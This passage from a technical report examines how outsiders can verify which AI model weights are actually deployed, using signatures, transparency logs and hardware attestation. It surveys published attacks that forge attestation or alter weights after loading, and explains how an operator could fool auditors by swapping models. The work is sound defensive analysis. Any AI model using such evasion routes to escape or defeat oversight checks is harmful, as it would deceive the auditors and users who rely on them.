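Here H is the hash function. Someone who remembers R₄ needs only P to check this equation. If the operator had altered or removed one of the first four entries, the left half of the tree would have a different digest, and the operator would have to break the hash function to find a P that satisfied the equation. The earlier entries usually don't make up exactly the left half of the tree, so the proof needs more digests, but their number grows only with the logarithm of the log's size.

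A dishonest operator could still show one log to most people and another, with an extra entry, to a single victim. Each log would grow consistently, so the victim's proofs would all pass. People can detect this *split view* only by comparing checkpoints.

Independent *witnesses* can compare checkpoints for everyone. A witness stores the last checkpoint it accepted. When the operator issues a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its signature only if the proof holds. Users reject any checkpoint that lacks enough witness signatures.

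If users require signatures from two out of three witnesses, an operator maintaining two conflicting histories needs two signatures for each, or four in total. With only three witnesses, at least one must sign both histories, which an honest witness would refuse to do. In general, if users require *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must cheat. If users require five out of seven, for example, at least three must cheat. The argument only works if the witnesses are independent, because seven witnesses run by one company could all cheat together.

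A public log of signatures doesn't by itself ensure that every user sees the same log or gets the same model. Google goes too far when it claims that, because Sigstore records signatures in such a log, "split-view attacks are not possible" and every user gets exactly the same model. A user who checks only the inclusion proof in a signature file could be looking at a tree that the log's operator built just for them. Even if the operator is honest, a publisher can sign and log two different models.

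### What a log prevents and what it exposes

A developer might want to give one customer a secretly altered model, perhaps because a government has demanded it. Without a public log, the developer can sign a second manifest for the altered model and send it only to that customer. The signature is valid, and nobody else sees the manifest.

If the customer's software requires a witnessed log entry, the altered model will pass the check only if the developer makes the second signature public. The log doesn't stop the customer from receiving the altered model.

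An entry in a public log can contain just a digest of the manifest, so an outsider may see that the developer signed something on a certain day without knowing whether it was a routine update or a special version for one person. The evidence is much stronger if the developer publishes a list with one digest for each version of its model. A second digest for the same version would then prove that something was wrong, and customers could refuse any copy whose digest wasn't on the list.

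Someone also has to watch the log for entries the company didn't make. An insider with access to the company's signing identity can still pass off their own model as the company's, and users may load it before the company notices the entry. Sigstore presents monitoring as a way to stop this, but monitoring only reveals it afterwards. Checking the log every hour gives the company a much better chance of warning users in time than checking only after a complaint.

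A log also helps after someone steals a long-lived key. If users accept only logged signatures, the thief can't backdate a new signature. A publisher that knows when the theft happened can then tell users to reject everything signed after it and keep trusting earlier releases.

### Who signs and who checks

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software on 4 April 2025. The announcement, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), stated that open hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face did not indicate whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had meant to produce.

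Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it says it was the first major model hub to do so. The catalogue includes other companies' models, such as a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users check with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but a user would need a signature or digest from Meta to check whether it matches Meta's original.

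OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and later displays whether the signature is valid. Publishers don't have to do anything, which removes the most likely reason for not signing. But the signature doesn't protect the model before upload, and the hub will also sign a model that an intruder uploads from a hijacked account. Users also have to trust Kaggle, because it confirms the uploader's identity and requests the signature.

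Hugging Face has relied mainly on scanning. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), the site scans for malware, unsafe pickle files and exposed passwords or keys, while PyTorch Hub performs no automated scans or integrity checks. Scanning can catch a malicious script like the one in the fake OpenAI repository, but it offers little protection against someone who changes a few weights, because the altered file contains no malware.

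It is unclear whether Hugging Face or the largest AI laboratories had made signing routine by late 2026, or how many users check existing signatures. Neither NVIDIA nor OpenSSF gives a figure for such checks in its announcements. The record of ordinary software is discouraging. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites a 2016 finding that only about 4 per cent of projects on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, listed a signature. It also cites 2023 research by Woodruff showing that many PyPI signatures were impossible to verify, in some cases because the public key was missing. This suggests that few users were checking those signatures, since someone would probably have complained otherwise.

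The developer's signature covers only the original weights, so it can't verify a quantized copy. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records linking quantized copies to the original weights. The record for a quantized file would include digests of the original weights, the new file and the conversion program, along with the rounding error in each layer. A verifier could reject a file whose errors were unusually large.

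The proposal is an individual draft by one author, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF hasn't endorsed this one. Liu and Tsai point out that a small, targeted edit can stay within the permitted errors. They also note that a verifier can use a digest to identify the conversion program, but can't learn from it how to build an equivalent one on another machine. The draft would give users a record of who claims to have converted the model, and from what, but users would still have to trust that the converter was honest.

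## Remote attestation of a running model

A signed manifest lets people check files they have downloaded, but users of a hosted model receive only its answers, so they need evidence from the machine that runs it. Remote attestation builds this evidence as a chain that starts when the machine powers on. Each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it, and a key inside the hardware signs the result. The chain covers the weights only if its designers have added a step to hash them.

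### Measured boot

A computer starts by running a small program built into its hardware. That program loads a second one, which loads a third, and so on until the operating system and its applications are running. In *measured boot*, each program hashes the next one before starting it and sends the digest to a register, a small store inside protected hardware. Many computers keep these registers in a separate security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which can sign the register values for a remote verifier.

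Software can't write a value of its choice into the register. It can only *extend* the register, which means hashing the old value together with a new digest:

new = H(old || digest of next component)

Here H is a hash function and || joins two strings end to end. The register starts at zero, and only a restart resets it.

Suppose a machine loads its firmware, then a program that disables remote logins, then the program that serves the model. If their digests are *f*, *d* and *s*, the register takes three values in turn:

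R₁ = H(0 || f)

R₂ = H(R₁ || d)

R₃ = H(R₂ || s)

A verifier who knows the three digests can calculate R₃ and compare it with the value the hardware signed.

A dishonest operator might start the serving program, log in and tamper with it, and only then disable logins. The register would then hold H(H(R₁ || s) || d), which differs from R₃ unless the operator has found a collision. If the operator never disables logins, the register holds H(R₁ || s), and to reach R₃ they would have to extend it with a value *x* for which H(H(R₁ || s) || x) = R₃. Finding one would break the hash function's second-preimage resistance. A malicious program also can't hide by giving a false digest for itself, because the program before it has already recorded the true one.

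The machine usually also keeps a log of the individual digests, so a verifier can see which component differs. The log doesn't need separate protection, because an edited log won't reproduce the register's value.

Measured boot records what a machine loads but doesn't block anything. *Secure boot* stops a machine from starting software that lacks an approved signature, but this alone gives a remote verifier no evidence of what the machine loaded. In measured boot, nothing measures the built-in program that runs first, so the verifier has to trust it. If this root of trust records false digests, every later check can succeed on a compromised machine.

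### A confidential virtual machine

Providers often serve models from virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that share physical hardware. The cloud operator manages them with a program called a *hypervisor*, which can normally read and change all their memory. An operator could therefore wait until measured boot has produced the right values and then edit the running program. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot access and detects attempts to swap or replay parts of it. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX.

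*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version measures a virtual machine as it starts. AMD's chips contain a small separate processor, the Secure Processor, which has its own software and keys. The hypervisor gives it the virtual machine's initial memory one page at a time. For each page, the Secure Processor fills in a record with the page's address, type and access permissions, the SHA-384 digest of its contents, and the running digest of the pages so far. It then hashes the record to get the new running digest. This is the extend rule with extra fields, so loading the same code at a different address also changes the result.

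The final value is the *launch digest*. It typically covers the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the initial file system, the kernel's start-up options and the processor's starting state. A distant verifier can then check the machine in five steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. Software in the virtual machine asks the Secure Processor for a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own, which include or depend on the nonce.
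3. The Secure Processor puts the launch digest, those 64 bytes, its firmware versions and the machine's security settings into a report of about one kilobyte, and signs it with a key unique to the chip.
4. The verifier checks the certificates. AMD's root key vouches for a key that covers one family of processors, and that key vouches for the chip's own key.
5. The verifier compares the contents of the report with the values it expects.

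A valid signature proves only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware. An attacker who rents such a machine and loads malicious software on it will still get a valid signature. The verifier therefore needs to know the correct launch digest in advance, which usually means rebuilding the software byte for byte. It should also check that debugging is off and that the firmware isn't an old version with known flaws. Asad and colleagues add that the verifier should keep its own copy of AMD's root certificate, because someone who controls the network could supply a false one.

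The chip derives its signing key from its firmware versions and secrets that AMD fused into it during manufacture. This is supposed to stop a chip with old firmware from signing as if it ran a newer version. Researchers have defeated this protection on one generation of chips by extracting the underlying secret, which is enough to forge reports.

The virtual machine also creates a new key pair and includes a hash of the public key in the 64 bytes, along with the nonce. Users encrypt their prompts to that key, so only the machine that holds the private key can read them. Otherwise, an operator could relay a report from a machine running the expected software and send the user's prompts to a different one. If the data won't fit in 64 bytes, the software can put it in a longer document and include that document's hash in the report.

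Normally a verifier discovers a modified machine only after it has started. To prevent this, the machine's owner can give the hypervisor a signed statement of the expected launch digest, and the Secure Processor will then complete the launch only if the digest matches. The attestation report also identifies the owner's signing key, so a verifier can approve the signer instead of keeping a list of every acceptable digest. This is convenient for software that changes often, but a verifier who checks only the signer won't notice when the owner approves a different program.

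Intel's TDX works in much the same way. It also has four registers that software can extend after launch, which gives designers another place to record what the machine loads later.

The launch digest doesn't cover anything that arrives after the machine starts, such as files on a mounted disk or downloads from the network. Weights nearly always arrive this way because they are so large. A report also can't rule out that an intruder has since exploited a bug in the running software. A fresh nonce shows that the machine is responding now, but the measurements still describe the software as it was when it loaded. *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a commercial service from the AI company Cohere, therefore goes too far in claiming that the result reflects the machine's current state because the service keeps producing fresh evidence.

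### What the GPU reports

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory, so the protected area has to include them. NVIDIA introduced a confidential-computing mode with its H100 generation. NVIDIA has published few details of how the mode works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together a description from patents, open driver code and their own experiments.

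To provide this protection, the GPU has to work with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The two exchange data over an encrypted link because the operator can tap the connection between them. The GPU also blocks the host from reading a protected region of GPU memory, where the weights are stored unencrypted while the model runs.

Before the GPU is used, a verifier inside the virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA's root, and queries NVIDIA's online service to check whether any of them has been revoked. It then requests a signed report from the GPU. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the digest of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference manifests for the installed driver and firmware versions and compares every record with the allowed values in the manifests. If all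 the records match, the user can set the GPU to accept work.

Gu and colleagues don't list the 64 records individually, but they mention none that covers a model's weights, and the procedure makes such a record very unlikely. The acceptable values come from NVIDIA, which can't know what model each customer will load. The check also happens before the GPU accepts any work, so the weights usually haven't arrived yet. A GPU should therefore pass the check whether the model it is about to receive is genuine or altered.

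### How the weights enter the chain

Neither the processor nor the GPU measures the weights, so the serving program has to. The verifier identifies that program from the launch digest and checks in its source code that it hashes whatever weights it loads and reports the digest accurately. If the signed report contains the digest of the reference copy, the program must have loaded the reference copy. A program written to deceive could report any digest, so this evidence is worthless to someone who doesn't know what the program does.

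The simplest method is to hash the weights at startup. The program copies them into protected memory, hashes that copy, and includes the digest in the document that the report commits to. It then runs the model from the same copy.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports that hashing took 58 to 65 seconds for models with seven to nine billion parameters. If each weight took up two bytes, the hashing speed was about 0.3 gigabytes a second, and a two-terabyte model would need about two hours. The system computes a single SHA-256 digest over all the weights. Using a Merkle tree instead would shorten the delay.

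Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in confidential machines, uses a Merkle tree differently. The machine's attested configuration includes the root digest of the weights and turns on dm-verity, a Linux feature. Whenever the machine reads a block of weights from the disk, the kernel hashes the block, checks it against the tree, and refuses to pass it on if it doesn't match. The attestation therefore identifies the expected weights before the machine has read any of them, and an operator who swaps the files partway through can't get the altered weights loaded.

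Tinfoil's method protects reads from one disk volume. It would not check weights that the serving program fetched from the network, so a verifier still has to read that program's code.

The other main method is to encrypt the weights and release the key only to an attested machine. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out a reference design for this. The encrypted weights can be stored in ordinary cloud storage. When the protected program starts, it creates a temporary key pair and sends a key server a signed attestation report containing the public key. The server checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back. The program can then decrypt the weights inside protected memory.

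Key release gives the model's owner good evidence about where the weights have gone. If the encryption also detects tampering, as modern schemes do, nobody without the key can alter the stored weights unnoticed. Key release gives a user much less evidence, because the owner can encrypt a different model with the same key, and the attested program will decrypt and run it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loading program that can serve many models, so the launch digest can stay the same when the owner changes the weights. The user can know which model is running only if the program also reports a digest of the weights.

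Whoever controls the key server's rules can get around the protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over the model owner's account with a cloud provider, edits the key policy, and decrypts the weights directly. A key server that the owner runs separately avoids this but is harder to build safely. A third option is to run the key server inside the protected environment, so the key never leaves it.

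In NVIDIA's reference architecture, a model provider delivers an encrypted model to a customer that runs it on its own machines. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives the provider control of the key policy and the list of approved measurements. This suits a provider worried about theft, but a customer who might receive an altered model would want an independent record of the weights' digest.

Users of a large service can't easily attest every machine that might answer them. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a cluster design in which a central service, itself running in an attested machine, checks each workload. It issues certificates and releases decryption keys only to workloads that pass. Users can then rely on a certificate, but a flaw in the central service could let a bad machine into the cluster.

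### What outsiders can check in existing systems

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to link a running model to its safety tests. It assumes that the developer won't reveal its weights and the auditor won't reveal its test questions. Both send their material, encrypted, to a protected machine. The machine runs the tests in a sandbox, signs a statement that ties the result to the digests of the weights, the audit code and the test data, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.

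When the developer deploys the model, another protected machine fetches the statement and hashes the weights it receives. If the digests differ, it stops. Otherwise it answers the user's prompt and signs a statement that covers the weights, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. An outsider can therefore check, without seeing the weights, that an answer came from the model the auditor tested.

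The design also helps with quantized copies, whose digests never match the original's. A protected machine can quantize the model and sign a statement linking the smaller file's digest to the original's. Users then don't have to trust whoever converted the model, as they would with only a signed record of the conversion.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could have the small version audited and deploy the full one, with the statement linking them as evidence that the audit still applies. This inference is weak because the two versions can behave differently, even though the statement proves where the small one came from. In the prototype, which used Llama-3.1-8B, a quantized copy scored 51.4 per cent on a standard knowledge test and a higher-precision copy scored 58.9 per cent.

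In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the signed statement that accompanies each answer also covers any adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the main model. An outsider such as a regulator can check the statement, but the owner of a secret system prompt must first publish a digest of it. Requesting a hardware report for every answer would be slow, so the protected machine creates a signing key, has the hardware attest it once, and signs later statements with it. Even with a hardware report for each batch of work, attestation added at most 0.18 per cent to the running time, partly because the rest of the system is slow. In one application, attestation added between 6 and 11 milliseconds for each participant.

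Both systems are research prototypes that ran small models. Cohere sells a service, Model Vault Encrypted, that uses attestation for every connection. A program on the customer's side checks the evidence from the processor and the GPU before it sends any data, and it does not connect if a measurement is wrong. On AMD machines, this program checks the evidence itself, with help from an NVIDIA service for the GPU. On Intel machines, Intel checks the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes.

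Cohere publishes the expected measurements as signed releases and says the software is open source and reproducibly built, so an outsider should be able to learn a lot about the code that handles a prompt. Cohere lists the measured components as firmware, the kernel, the inference workload, the container policy (rules about which programs may run) and the GPU's firmware and driver. Weights aren't listed by name. "Inference workload" might include them, but a customer shouldn't assume that it does.

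Adding the weights should be easy. According to Cohere's *Supported Models*, the encrypted service runs open models from families such as Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone can download these models and compute their digests, so publishing the running copy's digest would reveal nothing secret.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes images of the software its servers run and records their measurements in a public log. A device sends its request only to servers whose attested software is in that log. Schnabl and colleagues compare this system to their own design, in which anyone can rebuild and inspect the environment. The comparison is generous to Apple, which has released source code for only some components, so outsiders have to study the rest in compiled form. Apple mainly promises to keep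 requests private, and it is less clear whether an outsider can use the evidence to show which weights produced an answer.

### Performance cost

Early prototypes were slow because they couldn't use GPUs. The *Attestable Audits* prototype ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) a second, against 202 on a GPU without protection. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues reported a ratio of 21.7, but their figures give that ratio for an unprotected processor. They expected a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

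That estimate now looks far too pessimistic. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with protection on and off, using NVIDIA's B200 GPUs and Intel's TDX:

| Work | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| One GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs serving a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
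| Eight GPUs serving the same model | About 3% |
| Poorly configured serving software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPU's calculations run at nearly full speed, but communication is slower because each command to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. A test program that imitated a language model sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, and protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the program bundled the commands into one submission, the step took only 4 per cent longer. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data with one another.

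Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential-computing software, so they have an interest in low numbers. However, they publish their settings and report the bad configurations along with the good ones. They didn't measure attestation or machine startup time. Loading will also be somewhat slow, since data reached each GPU at only about 10 gigabytes a second, and a GPU that holds 150 gigabytes of weights would need about 15 seconds to receive them. Neither this delay nor the hashing is likely to matter much for a service that runs for days between restarts.

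### Use in international agreements

Countries that agree to limit dangerous AI systems may want to test each other's models. A country could cheat by submitting a harmless model for testing and deploying a different one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how an inspector could rule this out when the cheater is a well-funded state.

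They propose running the tests in a trusted execution environment that accepts only code both countries have approved, so that neither sees the other's secrets. The inspector would then check that the code and weights in the test match those in deployment. In 2024 they thought minimal versions would probably be available soon, and the *Attestable Audits* prototype has since shown that the basic procedure works. But they doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough to withstand attacks by a state. That doubt is well founded, because the countries would own the machines. AMD's protection, for example, assumes that whoever physically holds the hardware won't attack it with specialised equipment.

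The choice of hardware is also a political problem, because AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies. Another country would have to trust that the United States government couldn't obtain their signing keys. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several vendors, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. A forger would then have to defeat every vendor's hardware to fool everyone, but a thief could steal the weights or the test questions by defeating any one of them.

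Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often make up for missing technology. For instance, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras, neither of which depends on a chip's signing key.

Inspectors would also need to know about every machine that runs a model. A country can attest a thousand machines honestly and run a different model on others that it never declares. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor all copies of a deployed model. They see one promising approach in using strong security to keep the weights inside a single data centre and monitoring that data centre closely.

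## Where attestation has failed

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published several ways to forge attestation reports on current server processors from Intel and AMD. The attacks targeted assumptions the cryptography depends on, such as a secret key staying secret or a memory module storing what the processor sends it. They did not break any hash function or signature scheme, so a verifier who checked every signature correctly could still have accepted a false report.

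### Stolen signing keys

A server processor encrypts data before sending it to separate memory modules. On current Intel and AMD server chips, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted bits. Someone who watches the memory traffic can't decrypt it directly, but they can use repeats to work out which encrypted block stands for which value, and in some cases recover a secret key.

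Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used this weakness in WireTap, an attack they published in October 2025. In a server with a third-generation Intel Xeon processor, they placed an *interposer*, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket. Intel acknowledges that such attacks can reach the attestation keys of SGX, its older TEE, which protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. The equipment cost about $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test instruments.

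Later that month, researchers from the same universities extended the method to DDR5, the type of memory in today's servers. Their attack, TEE.fail, works against Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek puts the cost of its interposer at under $1,000. The attacker must also control the operating system. The attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 as affected and treats the attack as out of scope. AMD also treats it as out of scope and plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

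A forged processor report also undermines GPU attestation, because the program that checks an NVIDIA GPU runs inside a confidential virtual machine. Even if the GPU's own key is still secret, an operator with a stolen processor key can run that program on an unprotected machine, change its result, and sign a false report that the machine is protected.

The theft of one key can harm people who have never used the server it came from. A valid signature proves only that someone used a key the manufacturer had certified. A thief with a key from any genuine chip can use a computer without a TEE to sign a report containing a fresh nonce and any measurements they like. A verifier who accepts reports from any of a million chips therefore depends on all million keys staying secret. The thief can buy a server and attack it at home instead of breaking into a data centre.

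Software attacks can also expose secrets from a confidential virtual machine. In November 2026, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall, an attack in which a malicious hypervisor recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD released microcode (low-level processor code) to counter it in August and planned further updates for November. Skyfall doesn't forge attestation reports, but some serving programs sign their answers with a key kept inside the virtual machine. An operator who could read that key could sign answers from a different model.

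### Memory that keeps old data

A processor also needs *freshness*, a guarantee that it reads back the latest value it wrote. The memory encryption on Intel's and AMD's server chips doesn't provide this. If an old encrypted value stays in memory, it still decrypts correctly, and the processor can't detect that it is out of date.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that drops some writes to memory. The parts for each interposer cost $159 when built in batches of ten. The attacker must control the server's software and needs one brief visit to fit the device. The attack affects TDX, SEV-SNP and the current server version of SGX on machines with DDR5 memory.

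The most serious failure for checking AI copies involves Intel's TDX, whose trusted firmware records each virtual machine's launch measurement and signs it on request. Researchers started a virtual machine of their own, used stale data to gain access to its record, and replaced the measurement with that of a legitimate program. The firmware then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. An operator could do the same with a serving program that secretly edits prompts, and users would see the digest of a version that doesn't.

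On TDX's default setting, the researchers could also read a victim's memory and then restore the original data, leaving no sign of the intrusion. Intel's stronger setting, cryptographic integrity, blocks this part of the attack but not the forged measurement. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD and that no simple software patch can fix it.

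Researchers have known for some time that the processor doesn't check whether the data it reads from memory is current. Wilke's University of Lübeck dissertation describes an earlier attack that forged SEV-SNP reports after brief access to the memory modules. Battering RAM, published in autumn 2025, falsified SEV-SNP attestation on the older DDR4 memory with a device that Keysight says cost under $50. DDR5's new command format blocked Battering RAM's technique, but DDRop got around this by dropping writes. A real solution has to make the processor check that data is current, because attackers can keep finding new ways to interfere with the memory.

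### Faults in start-up and execution

A series of attacks has broken attestation on AMD's processors without physical access, using only the control that a dishonest cloud operator already has.

SEV-SNP relies on a table that records the owner of each page of memory and the access allowed to it. The Secure Processor, which also signs attestation reports, fills in the table when the server starts. If this step goes wrong, a hypervisor can change protected memory, including the records behind a virtual machine's attestation report.

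In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) used malicious start-up firmware to divert the Secure Processor's writes so that part of the table never took effect. The server still reported a successful start. The researchers could then forge attestation reports, or turn on debugging in a running virtual machine to give the hypervisor access to that machine's memory. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeds every time (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

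Other attacks achieved similar results by different methods. *RMPocalypse* (2025) corrupted the same table, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that overwriting eight bytes was enough. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the Secure Processor use out-of-date data while the rest of the chip read newer values. *Mior* (2026) diverted the Secure Processor's traffic to a device the researchers controlled. The Hacker News reports that this let them read and change a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers call Mior a software-only attack, although the server must contain a suitable device, such as a graphics card. Servers that run large AI models usually have several graphics cards.

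StackWarp, by contrast, can let an operator change what a program does even when the attestation report is accurate and its launch digest identifies the right program. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany found that a hypervisor could corrupt the stack pointer, a value that a program uses to track its data and where to resume after a subroutine. According to The Hacker News, they used this to run their own code inside a confidential virtual machine and to recover a private key from one faulty signature.

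| Attack on AMD | Made public | Control needed | Processor generations | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | Hypervisor | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Firmware updates |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode, July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Shown on Zen 5; fixes also cover Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
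| Staleus | 2026 | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | AMD accepted it as in scope and issued an advisory |
| Mior | November 2026 | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and a device | Shown on Zen 5; possible on Zen 3 and Zen 4 | First firmware August 2026; more due in December |

Fabricked, Staleus and Mior have a common cause. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that AMD treats the start-up firmware and the hypervisor as untrusted, yet both can reconfigure the connections inside the chip. The researchers argue that these settings are too complex to test exhaustively or verify formally. Mior is unrelated to the flaw that AMD fixed after Fabricked, which supports their argument and makes more failures of this kind seem likely.

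This doesn't show that Intel's chips are safer than AMD's. Schlüter and colleagues also considered Intel, but gave up because Intel's checks on the corresponding settings are proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes more about its design, so outsiders can find more of its mistakes.

### The right report from the wrong machine

An accurate attestation report about one machine doesn't help a user whose data goes to another, so designers tie the report to the encrypted connection. Attested TLS does this for TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections.

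In 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of linking remote attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, so a user could verify a legitimate server but encrypt data to a compromised one. The flaw affects Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Because it is in the protocol, an attacker needs no special hardware to exploit it.

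SC Media traces the problem to the protocol's focus on which software a server runs rather than where the server is. Two machines running the same program have the same launch digest, even if one is in a guarded data centre and the other in the attacker's office. A user who wants answers from a particular machine therefore has to check its identity as well as its software. An IETF working group is adding formal verification to its work on the protocol, which should catch some such mistakes before companies build products around them.

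### Changes after loading

If someone changes a weight in memory after the program has hashed it, the report still contains the old digest and its signature is still valid.

Memory chips can allow such changes even when the attestation software has no flaw. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so often that electrical charge leaks from their neighbours and flips bits there. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used this attack on the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, and cut the accuracy of image classifiers from about 80 per cent to under 1 per cent by flipping a single bit in a model's weights.

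One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store numbers. In the 16-bit float16 format, flipping one particular bit multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, turning 0.5 into 32,768. A value that large can outweigh everything else the model calculates.

A crude change like this would be easy to notice. But in 2026, researchers from the University of North Carolina and Georgia Tech reported using bit flips to gain read and write access to any GPU or main memory in some cases (Sims, *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*). An attacker with that access could edit the weights carefully instead of at random.

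Both results come from workstation and consumer cards with GDDR6 memory, not from the data-centre GPUs that support confidential computing. Sims reports no known use outside the laboratory. NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction, which reduces speed by about 10 per cent, but the newer research found that this only slows the attack. The researchers also suggested a setting that restricts which memory the GPU can reach.

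The serving program can hash the weights again while the model runs. Weights don't change during normal use, so any difference from the first digest is a warning. Frequent checks would catch a lasting change caused by a memory fault or a Rowhammer attack. They wouldn't catch an attacker who restored the original weights before each check, or an operator who had used one of the AMD flaws to alter the serving program, because the altered program could report the first digest without hashing anything.

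### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD fix software attacks on their TEEs but generally decline to fix attacks that use an interposer. Intel didn't issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. It cites its 2021 statement that its server memory encryption gives limited secrecy, and no integrity or replay protection, against someone with physical access. Both companies say DDRop is also outside their threat models.

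Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He has a good case against the marketing, since vendors promote these products as a way to keep data private from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines. But Intel and AMD did document that they exclude physical attacks, and a buyer who read the technical papers would have known.

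Whether excluding physical attacks is reasonable depends on whom the user distrusts. A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company may worry mainly about remote intruders and other customers. It can expect the company to guard its buildings and screen its staff, so an attack that requires opening a server is a fairly small concern.

The hospital is still exposed to a key stolen elsewhere, however. If its software accepts a report from any genuine Intel chip, guards at one data centre can't protect it against a key that a thief took from a second-hand server. Intel says that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold, and that users should understand how those machines are physically protected. This defence works only if the verifier checks certificates against a list of the ones the owner has identified.

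The exclusion is much harder to accept when the operator is the party under suspicion. An AI developer that wants to run a different model from the one its auditor approved can send its own technician to fit an interposer, and its guards will let the technician in. A government that has promised other countries not to run a dangerous model can order a data centre to cooperate. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during delivery, and legal compulsion among the ways an attacker could get access.

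In those cases, the vendors have excluded the person the attestation is supposed to check. A report from such a machine is still some evidence, because cheating requires skill and a conspiracy that somebody might reveal. But $159 in parts and a few minutes with the server aren't much of an obstacle to a company or a state. An auditor or inspector shouldn't treat the report as proof unless someone independent controls access to the hardware.

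### What the remedies can do

Firmware updates are the best answer to software attacks, because verifiers can refuse reports from machines without the updates. After Fabricked, for example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) set a minimum firmware version for each processor family. For StackWarp, the CISPA researchers also advise that machines needing strong integrity turn off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once.

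Updates arrive late, though. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and the first fix came out on 26 November. Cloud companies then have to install the fixes, and Microsoft was still working on the AMD machines in its Azure cloud when RMPocalypse became public. An update also can't repair reports that a vulnerable machine has already signed. Anyone who stores reports as evidence should keep the firmware versions with them, so that people can later judge which reports to doubt.

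A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft, and a thief who uses the key sparingly may never be detected. The manufacturer could instead revoke the keys of every chip with the weakness, but this would also cut off all the honest owners. Issuing new keys for the same chips wouldn't help for long, because an attacker could extract those with the same equipment.

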